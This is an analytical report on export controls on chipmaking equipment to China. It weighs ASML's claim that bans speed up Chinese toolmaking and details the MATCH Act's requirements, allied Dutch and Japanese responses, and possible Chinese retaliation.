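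Scanners would be harder to keep running than etching, deposition and cleaning machines, where Chinese toolmakers are close to their foreign competitors. Shanghai Aishengna planned to make only about five immersion scanners in 2026. When YMTC and SMIC lost American support, ASML continued to service Chinese fabs, and Tokyo Electron could sell them other machines. A ban by all three countries would take away that Dutch and Japanese help as well.

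## Whether tighter controls speed up China's own toolmaking

Chinese toolmakers have taken a growing share of their home market since 2021, especially in etching, but in lithography they have barely begun to replace ASML. ASML's executives say that tighter controls would speed up this growth and that foreign companies would permanently lose their place in China. They are probably right about etching, deposition and cleaning machines, but the argument is much weaker for lithography scanners, at least for the next few years. Nobody appears to have measured how much of China's progress the controls have caused.

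### How a ban could help Chinese suppliers

A ban would force Chinese fabs to buy immature domestic machines, which would improve through use. The orders would also help pay for research, and the government would have a stronger reason to add its own money.

The foreign company's loss could be permanent even if Washington lifted the ban, because a fab tunes its process to each model of machine. Once the fab's engineers have spent months getting good wafers out of a Chinese etching machine, going back to Lam would mean repeating much of that work.

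Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, made this case in November 2026 at an event held by the American news outlet Semafor. He said that controls should protect very advanced technology, but should not leave a country so hopeless that it puts "two or even three times the effort" into developing its own. The quotation is translated from a Chinese-language report of the event, *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026), by the news site 观察者网. Fouquet favors continuing to sell China older machines, so that it stays behind and keeps buying from the West. He said ASML's share of the Chinese market has been close to 100 percent for almost 30 years.

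Fouquet added that a servicing ban would leave ASML unable to see how its machines in China are running. 观察者网 reported him as saying that some of ASML's peers have already lost servicing work to other brands.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, complained in October that Congress wanted to restrict technology that was already eleven years old, and that the bill would make "even that technology" impossible in China. Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026) reports that he also expected Chinese companies to copy Western technology illegally, and sooner, if the bill passed. Unlike learning through customers, copying requires machines to take apart, and China already has hundreds of ASML's scanners. A ban on new sales would give Chinese companies more reason to copy, and they would still have those scanners to copy from.

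### Etching, deposition and cleaning

The research firm MIR has estimated how much of the money spent on chipmaking equipment in China goes to Chinese suppliers. 芯智讯, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, gives these figures:

| Type of equipment | Chinese share, 2021 | Chinese share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | 10% | 37% |
| Cleaning | 23% | 30% |
| All equipment for making wafers into chips | 10% | 21% |
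| Equipment for later stages, such as packaging | 19% | 36% |

If the Chinese share of equipment for making chips averages 21 percent and is well above that in etching and cleaning, it must average less than 21 percent across the remaining machines. China's semiconductor industry association put the Chinese share below 25 percent in both inspection and ion implantation in early 2026.

Foreign suppliers have begun to lose sales in China. The Chinese equipment market was almost flat in 2025, at $49.3 billion, but five large Japanese equipment companies sold 12 percent less there in the year to March 2026, their first combined fall. The three that make machines for the chips themselves, including Tokyo Electron and Screen, sold 20 percent less. 芯智讯 attributes this mainly to Chinese competition. But Japan extended its control list in May 2025, near the start of that financial year, so part of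 the decline may come from sales that METI refused or that exporters did not attempt.

The Chinese share is higher by another measure. Domestic machines made up about 35 percent of those installed at fabs in China in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier (Wang 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이 2026), a Korean report, gives both this figure and a 23 percent share of Chinese companies' spending on new equipment, which is close to MIR's estimate. If the two percentages cover the same machines and the higher one counts units, the average Chinese machine costs a little over half as much as the average foreign one. Part of that difference comes from scanners, which are very expensive and nearly all foreign.

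Chinese toolmakers also gained world market share in 2025, particularly in ion implantation, deposition, etching and cleaning, according to *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Lithography remained one of their weakest areas.

Growth has not made the industry very profitable. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found from company accounts that nine of the ten listed Chinese toolmakers raised their revenue in the first half of 2026, by between 13.9 and 49.1 percent, but most did not improve their gross margins. In Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*, an industry official says dozens of companies now make much the same machines. Insiders say in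 the same article that American-led restrictions hastened the industry's growth and that the many new companies now need to merge. A protected market can thus produce many suppliers with too little profit to pay for difficult research, which weakens the argument that a ban would quickly create strong competitors.

### Domestic scanners

Reports disagree about who makes China's own immersion scanners. The technology site 快科技, in *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), writes that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) had a scanner for 28-nanometre chips accepted in 2025 and began mass production in 2026, but gives no source or production figure. Tom's Hardware instead named Shanghai Aishengna and reported that the company plans about five machines for 2026.

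Five domestic scanners would replace about 6 percent of the roughly 90 that ASML delivered to China in 2024 if they worked as well, which they probably do not yet. "28-nanometre" refers to the chips the machine is meant to make in ordinary use. Whether it could also make 7-nanometre chips by multi-patterning depends largely on its overlay, which 快科技 does not report. A fab also needs a scanner to run fast and seldom break down, and only long use in production can show whether it does.

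Chinese EUV machines are further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Those dates are for the first chips, and a machine that a fab could rely on could take years longer. ASML delivered its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, and chipmakers began large-scale production with the technology only in 2019.

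A Chinese team has the advantage of knowing that the method works, and it may be able to study ASML's parts. But engineers cannot learn everything about building a machine by studying a finished one, and *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) stresses how limited such copying is. For example, the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors in ASML's EUV machines, and an engineer who measured one precisely would still have to learn how to polish a copy.

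The EUV project is the best available example of what a complete ban does. China responded with a large secret effort to build its own scanner, as one would expect from Fouquet's argument. Six years after the Dutch government stopped licensing sales, the project had generated EUV light but had not made any chips.

### The reported 50 percent requirement

Chinese chipmakers do not choose their suppliers freely, even when foreign machines are on sale. Reuters reported in December 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that the authorities were requiring companies that wanted to build or expand a fab to show that at least half the equipment would be Chinese. The government has not published such a rule. According to the report, officials usually rejected plans that fell short but made allowances for advanced production lines that needed machines no Chinese company could supply.

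If the report is correct, Chinese makers of etching and cleaning machines already have the guaranteed customers that ASML says a ban would give them. A further ban would still bring them more orders, but it would change less than ASML suggests. The requirement helps Chinese scanner makers much less, since a fab can fill its quota with other machines and keep buying scanners from ASML. A ban on immersion scanners would therefore create guaranteed customers mainly for Chinese scanner makers, which are the suppliers least able to serve them.

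The memory maker YMTC has gone beyond the reported minimum. It is aiming for 70 percent domestic equipment but still depends on foreign machines for its advanced memory, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026). Chinese suppliers already provided more than half of the equipment for its third fab, well above the average of 35 percent. The United States put YMTC on the Entity List in 2022, so controls seem to have pushed it toward Chinese tools. However, flash memory depends more on etching and deposition than on fine lithography, so YMTC would find it easier than most chipmakers to buy Chinese machines even without US controls.

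### The reply that China would do it anyway

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee and sponsors the MATCH Act, disputes that sales keep China dependent. He said that "Beijing will inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and then push ASML and others out of the market. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) took the remark from the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. On this view, Fouquet's strategy only helps China make the chips it will use to overtake its suppliers.

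China's policy supports the claim that it wanted its own toolmakers long before 2022. The government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made domestic chip production a goal of its Made in China 2025 programme the following year. By 2021, Chinese companies had 23 percent of the domestic market for cleaning machines. ChinaTalk also argues that the fear that tighter controls will speed up Chinese toolmaking is "on weak legs", though it takes this fear more seriously for etching and deposition than for lithography.

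The controls may have made a difference even though China's effort began before them, because a government can pursue the same aim with more or less money and urgency. Part of the effort in 2021 may also have been a response to earlier restrictions, such as the EUV ban and SMIC's addition to the US Entity List.

Controls can also hold back Chinese toolmakers, which need foreign valves, pumps, optics and other components. The American rules of 2022 already restricted items that would help China build its own chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act could go further because it covers facilities that belong to Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC, Huxiu reports. These companies have record orders but may deliver late because they are waiting for components, according to *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026). A ban that increased their orders but reduced their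 supply of parts could slow them down for some time.

According to the pseudonymous engineer @lithos_graphein, supporters in Washington expect the controls to stop working once China has its own lithography machines, so they want to tighten them before then. This reasoning accepts that China will catch up and treats the delay as the benefit. It fails only if the ban speeds up China's toolmaking enough to outweigh how much it hampers China in the meantime.

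### Telling the two accounts apart

If lost access drives Chinese progress, domestic suppliers should gain faster in machines that foreign companies can no longer sell than in those still freely on sale, and faster at restricted fabs than at others. If Beijing's policy and the size of the market drive it instead, the gains should be similar across machines and fabs.

The published figures allow only rough comparisons, and these conflict. The control lists contain few machines for packaging and testing, yet MIR's figures show the Chinese share of such equipment in China almost doubling between 2021 and 2025, much as it did for the more tightly controlled equipment used in earlier stages. That suggests a common cause, such as industrial policy. In the world market in 2025, however, Tavenner found that Chinese companies gained ground in machines for making chips and lost ground in every major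 category of assembly, testing and packaging equipment. Both findings can be correct, because MIR's figures cover four years in China and Tavenner's cover a single year worldwide.

A second comparison is between etching and cleaning. Chinese companies' share rose by 27 percentage points in etching, where American companies were strong and had to stop serving the advanced fabs in 2022. It rose by only 7 points in cleaning, where Japanese companies could keep selling unlisted machines to those fabs. This fits ASML's argument, but Chinese cleaning companies started from a higher share, and newer memory chips and multi-patterning have increased demand for etching in particular.

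Any such comparison has two further problems. Governments chose to control machines that China could not make, so slow progress in a controlled type may reflect the difficulty of making it rather than a lack of effort by Chinese companies. Demand has also surged for reasons other than the controls. 이 mentions a worldwide shortage of equipment alongside the American controls, and Chen (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion*, attributes the toolmakers' growth to AI investment and new memory fabs as well as to the replacement of imports.

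A proper test would need yearly market shares for each type of machine, starting before 2019, and the date each control took effect. It would also need to separate purchases by restricted fabs from those by unrestricted ones. Market research firms hold some of this data, but no one appears to have published such a study.

### Which machines the argument fits

The argument is strong for most etching, deposition and cleaning machines. If the Japanese government stopped Tokyo Electron from selling an etching machine to a Chinese fab, a Chinese company could probably soon supply one and would keep the customer, though its machine might be slower or less reliable. It is uncertain how much faster Chinese toolmakers would grow, because the reported 50 percent requirement is already shifting orders to them. The argument is weaker for the most specialised machines, as YMTC's continued dependence on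 foreign equipment suggests, and for inspection machines, where Chinese suppliers are still weak and a cutoff would hurt fabs for longer.

For immersion scanners, the argument is weak in the short run and more plausible in the long run. No Chinese company could replace ASML's deliveries within a few years, so a ban would deny fabs machines they could not get elsewhere. But ASML supplies almost the whole market and would lose it, and its Chinese rivals would gain their first customers who have no alternative. The argument is no reason to lift the ban on EUV scanners, because China already has every incentive to build its own.

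ASML has been the most prominent company to argue that tighter controls speed up China's own toolmaking, although it sells the machines that China would find hardest to replace. Tokyo Electron could support the argument with better evidence, because its Chinese competitors are already taking orders.

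## American pressure, from negotiation to the MATCH Act

American officials first asked the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their rules, then threatened to extend American law to their machines. Both countries added to their control lists, and in December 2024 the United States exempted them from the rule it had threatened to use. Neither restricted what its engineers may do in Chinese fabs. The MATCH Act would replace these negotiations with a 150-day deadline. By early December 2026 congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, but they had not published the final text.

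### The requests and the threat of 2024

In April 2024 the Biden administration asked the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines already in China. It got part of what it wanted that September, when the Netherlands extended its licensing of parts and software to the NXT:1970i and 1980i, but engineers still didn't need a license to service the machines.

In July, Bloomberg reported that American officials had told allies they might apply the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) if companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced chip technology. ASML would then have needed American licences for scanners built in the Netherlands. The threat was credible because Washington had claimed authority over some scanner sales the year before.

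In early September the three governments updated their lists within three days of one another. The FDPR for chipmaking equipment followed on 2 December. It exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

The exemption left ASML and Tokyo Electron free to ship unlisted machines to Chinese fabs that American companies could not supply. The American threat had led the Netherlands and Japan to add equipment to their control lists, but not to restrict sales to particular customers, and by granting the exemption the United States gave up its means of imposing those restrictions itself.

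### The talks of 2025

Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Trump administration officials had met Japanese and Dutch officials to discuss stopping Tokyo Electron's and ASML's engineers from maintaining equipment in China. No public restriction on that work followed. Both allies extended their control lists that spring, but the February talks cannot have been the cause, because the Dutch minister had signed her amendment on 13 January and METI had published its draft the same month.

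Jeffrey Kessler's threat of unilateral action in June also had no visible result. In November the administration suspended its extension of the Entity List to affiliates as part of a trade truce with Beijing. This weakened its position to demand new sacrifices from its allies, and Congress took over the effort.

### Pressure or the allies' own security concerns

| Allied measure | What preceded it | Better explanation |
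|---|---|---|
| Dutch halt to EUV licences, 2019 | American lobbying, reportedly with classified reports | Pressure, perhaps mixed with persuasion |
| First Dutch and Japanese lists, 2023 | Understanding of January 2023 | Pressure for the timing, national policy for the form |
| Partial revocation of ASML's licence, around New Year 2024 | An American request, according to Bloomberg | Probably pressure |
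| Dutch licensing of the 1970i and 1980i, September 2024 | American licensing of the same models | Pressure |
| Japan's revised thresholds, September 2024 | Updated American list two days earlier | Coordination under pressure |
| Dutch and Japanese amendments, spring 2025 | American list and exemption of December 2024 | Mostly pressure |
| Japan's wider catch-all control, October 2025 | A METI review that reported in April 2024 | Japan's own security concerns |
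| Move of Dutch items to the EU list, November 2025 | Work by the Commission and member states | European interests |

American pressure explains the timing of most of these steps. Several entries in the allies' control lists also use the same figures as the American ones, which would be unlikely if each government had started from its own assessment of the risk.

However, the timing of a decision doesn't show whether a government was coerced or persuaded. A government that acts after seeing American intelligence may have changed its mind about the danger. In October 2020, a Dutch defence ministry memo warned of advanced weapons in terms close to Washington's. The memo supports the view that Dutch officials came to share the American concern, but it can't explain the halt to EUV sales, which came a year earlier.

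American pressure failed most clearly on servicing. The successful requests concerned machines, which ministers could add to a list. Listing the 1970i and 1980i also returned control of their sales to The Hague. Limiting servicing by engineers would have needed new law in the Netherlands and offered no such benefit.

### What the MATCH Act asks of the allies

The U.S. House of Representatives draft of the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, dated 27 March 2026, instructs the Commerce and State departments to seek two restrictions from every "allied supplier country". The first is a countrywide control on key equipment, with a policy of refusing licences. The second is, in practice, a ban on supplying or servicing anything at certain facilities.

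An allied supplier country is any country that makes the covered equipment and is not a target. The definition of equipment includes components, so Germany would probably count because Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's scanners.

| Time after enactment | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Immediately | American diplomats open talks with the allies |
| 60 days | The agencies send Congress a list of covered equipment and facilities |
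| 90 days | They brief Congress on the talks, possible incentives and countries that have not acted |
| 150 days | They certify that all the allies have aligned, or name those that have not and extend American controls to them |
| 240 days | Latest deadline if the agencies use the waiver |
| 5 years | The Act expires |

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the allies would have until 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the waiver. The agencies can use the waiver only once, and only if the defence and energy secretaries agree. They must certify that allied governments are taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict as the American ones. They must also report what they have done to prevent China from stockpiling during the delay.

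The deadline is realistic for control lists, since the Netherlands took 120 days and Japan 177 days to respond to the American list of December 2024. It is much less realistic for controls on facilities and engineers, because Japan's last reform of its catch-all control took about eighteen months and a Dutch limit on servicing would have to go through parliament. The draft also allows "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect", and an ally that could not change its law in time would have to rely on that clause.

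### Machines, facilities and servicing

The draft covers all immersion DUV scanners regardless of overlay, including the oldest models, which the Dutch order leaves out. It also covers cryogenic etching machines, cobalt deposition machines, and deposition and etching machines for through-silicon vias, the vertical wiring in stacked memory.

Beyond this minimum, the agencies must add any machine or component that no target country makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. This test partly answers the objection that controls speed up Chinese toolmaking, because it does not add machines that Chinese companies already make well. It could also extend the bill to ASML's dry scanners, if officials find that China has no comparable product. The draft does not settle that question, so ASML could lose all its business in China, as Sjoerd Sjoerdsma warned, but his warning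 is premature.

The draft names 15 companies in its opening statement of Congress's views. Five are chipmakers or chip designers (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC), and the rest, such as Naura and AMEC, supply chipmaking equipment. That statement has no legal force. The binding part is the definition of a covered facility, which has two branches:

- a facility in China or another target country that makes advanced chips, unless it is an existing fab with a foreign owner;
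- any facility that has ever belonged to one of the five companies or to a toolmaker from a target country, or that manufactures at their direction.

The second branch extends to companies with a joint venture, a joint research agreement or a similar arrangement with any of these firms. It has no exception for foreign owners and doesn't require the facility to be in China. Read literally, it would include a fab in Avezzano, Italy, in which SMIC held a majority stake from 2016 to 2019. The drafters probably did not intend that. Another clause, on American exports, limits the controls to facilities in target countries, and a carefully drafted final text would repeat that limit here.

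Servicing covers work done in person or remotely, including installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting, adjustments to a fab's process and even advice on good maintenance practice. The countrywide controls apply to servicing as well as sales, so an ASML engineer could not recalibrate a 1980i at a Chinese-owned fab, even one that makes chips only for cars. These controls would still allow servicing at existing foreign-owned fabs, such as Samsung's in Xi'an.

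### The fallback

If the allies miss the deadline, the draft requires the agencies to extend American controls to the allies' machines. The agencies can claim jurisdiction over the finished machine, using the FDPR, a zero limit on controlled American content, or the presence of a chip probably made with American technology. Or they can restrict what foreign companies do with essential American components.

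The second method would be easier to enforce. The United States could forbid the use of the light sources Cymer makes in California in any scanner bound for China, without claiming authority over the rest of the machine. ASML could buy light sources from Gigaphoton instead, but only if Japan allowed it and ASML could qualify the replacement.

The agencies may lift these controls once an ally has aligned its rules, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened those rules. Allies would therefore still face the threat of controls after the first deadline, for as long as the Act was in force.

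### Changes to the bill and its status in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. Its supporters have scaled it back since its introduction, but it still covers immersion DUV scanners. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the allies would still have 150 days, and negotiators softened the servicing rules so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools, rather than being banned from doing so.

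The change may be smaller than it sounds. The March draft also required licences, and its policy of refusing every application made it a ban. Little has changed if the new version keeps that policy, but if it lets officials approve some applications, ASML could keep older fabs running.

The defence bill appeals to the MATCH Act's supporters because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the act entered a package of agreed changes to the Senate's version in mid-July, along with two bills on AI chips. Senate Democrats had just voted against starting debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. The House passed its own version, H.R. 8800, on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

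A scandal at Nvidia then gave all the China bills new momentum. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) described lawmakers pressing for at least four bills in November, including the MATCH Act. The scandal concerned AI chips, not Dutch or Japanese machines.

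Accounts of 3 December differ. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as reporting that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, "for the first time signaled his support" for the measures. Politico said committee members wanted them in the final package. Faisal writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them and that Scott's was the last approval needed. Some details in his article may not be reliable, since it also describes Huang as Nvidia's chief executive three weeks after Reuters reported Huang's departure.

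According to both accounts, the MATCH Act was not law on 5 December, but the senator most able to keep it out of the defence bill supported it. Negotiators had yet to release the text, which both houses would then have to pass and the president sign.

A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, failed at this stage a year earlier. It would have required Nvidia to offer its chips to American customers first. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported on 3 December that lawmakers had kept the act out of the defence bill two days before the bill's planned release. According to Faisal, the White House had backed Nvidia's lobbying.

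The administration had taken no public position on the MATCH Act by mid-July. In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of the curbs on AI chips, "We just need them enforced" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*). That suggests the administration has little interest in new laws, but Bessent was not talking about equipment. The president cannot strike one measure from a defence bill, so he would have to accept the MATCH Act or veto the whole bill.

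### ASML's possible losses

According to IO+, up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. At $1.15 to the euro, that is about €7.8 billion, or nearly all the Chinese revenue implied by the company's forecasts for 2026. The figure looks like an upper limit, because to lose that much in China, ASML would have to lose its dry scanner sales, its servicing income and its sales to foreign-owned fabs, as well as its immersion scanner sales.

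A narrower estimate starts from the roughly 90 immersion scanners that went to China in 2024. At an assumed average price of €50 million to €60 million, they would have brought in €4.5 billion to €5.4 billion, about half of ASML's sales in China that year. The same share of its expected Chinese sales in 2026 would be about €4 billion, not counting any lost servicing revenue.

ASML could recover some of the lost sales elsewhere. In 2023, other customers postponed their orders and Chinese fabs took the machines. Chipmakers expanding production for AI could now buy machines that would have gone to Chinese fabs, although many of them want newer models than the 1980i.

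Tokyo Electron's exposure is harder to estimate. Its 2024 sales to restricted Chinese customers are a poor guide because the bill would cover more fabs than the American lists did that year, and some of the company's machines might not fall under the countrywide controls.

### How the Netherlands, its European partners and Japan have responded

The Dutch government began with private diplomacy. NL Times reported that by late June ministers were in Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss the bill. By November the government was telling Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, repeated the objection in Beijing on 25 November, saying the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, as People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*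 (2026) reports. Raising the objection in Beijing gave Chinese state media useful material and probably did not help the Dutch case in Congress.

Prime Minister Rob Jetten has since announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). The cabinet also plans to stop the bill with the help of the European Commission, Germany and France, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*. If that fails, it would ask the US administration not to enforce the law and would consider countermeasures.

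Non-enforcement is more promising than it sounds. The draft requires the agencies to extend American controls, but they also decide whether an ally's rules have the same practical effect, so a friendly administration could accept a modest Dutch offer. The lawmakers who wrote the draft would notice, though, because it requires annual reports to Congress.

The EU could respond with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, which allows tariffs and other restrictions against a country that uses trade to force a policy change. But the Commission normally has four months to examine a case, and member states must then approve its finding by a qualified majority, so the procedure could easily outlast the 150 days. The Dutch government could act faster by delaying the export licences that scanners for American fabs already need, but that would hurt ASML and its best customers.

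Japan has not opposed the bill nearly as publicly as the Dutch government has. It has more to lose from the facility rules, because Tokyo Electron sells many unlisted machines and its American competitors already face such rules. But Japan relies on the United States for its defence and is in its own dispute with Beijing, which makes a public quarrel with Washington risky. Japan may accept the bill, be bargaining privately, or have decided to let the Dutch take the lead, and the public record does not show which.

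### The Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982

European governments have defeated an American control of this kind before. In the early 1980s, West European companies were supplying pipe, compressors and turbines for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, including several European firms that were building turbines to General Electric designs.

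The Europeans refused to comply. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors, and Britain used a recent statute to forbid British companies to obey. Washington cut off the companies that delivered from American goods and technology. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, an American-owned Dutch company, to fulfil its contract, ruling that international law did not support the American claim to jurisdiction. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, when he announced an understanding with the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc, though France denied that it had agreed to one. The pipeline was carrying gas to France by early 1984.

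The episode shows that an extraterritorial control can fail if allied governments resist together and order their companies by law to ignore it. The Dutch judgment also suggests that ASML's Chinese customers could sue in Dutch courts if the company broke a contract only because of American law.

The pipeline dispute does not show that resistance would succeed now. The pipeline served Europe's own energy supply, and four large governments were ready to defend it. ASML's sales to China matter mainly to the Netherlands, which already restricts some of them for security reasons. ASML also depends on Cymer's light sources and on American customers, so a Dutch order to ignore American law could cost the company more than the Chinese market is worth. European companies faced a similar choice in 2018, when the United States restored sanctions on Iran. The EU formally forbade them to comply with the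 sanctions, but most large companies left Iran anyway.

### Chinese retaliation

Only some of China's recent trade measures respond to controls on chipmaking equipment.

| Date | Chinese measure | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licensing of gallium and germanium exports to all countries | American and allied chip controls |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | American chip controls of the previous day |
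| October 2025 | Halt to exports from the Chinese plant of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner | Dutch government intervention in the company |
| October 2025 | Wider controls on rare earths, suspended in November | American trade measures, including the Entity List extension |
| Early 2026 | Curbs on dual-use exports to Japanese military users and organisations with military links | Japanese remarks on Taiwan |

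China announced the first measure three days after the Netherlands published its scanner order and three weeks before Japan's list took effect. Like the allies' controls, it named no target country. China's December 2024 ban applied only to the United States, although the Netherlands and Japan were also expanding their lists.

Japan has received more explicit warnings. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota feared for its supply of critical minerals. Japan extended its list in May 2025, and no retaliation on that scale followed.

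China's 2026 measures against Japan were harsher, but they had a different cause. In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a legal condition for using its armed forces. The curbs that followed show how much pressure Beijing is willing to put on Japan, but they are poor evidence of how it would respond to a ban on chipmaking equipment, because they targeted military users and defence companies.

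Beijing has objected to the MATCH Act since the spring. When senators moved to add it to the defence bill in July, China called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's response might depend on which government imposed the controls. If the Netherlands adopted them, China could treat them as a Dutch decision and punish the country, for example by restricting rare earth exports. If the United States imposed them, the Dutch government could say that it had opposed them, and ASML would be the more likely target under China's new decree against companies that carry out foreign extraterritorial laws.
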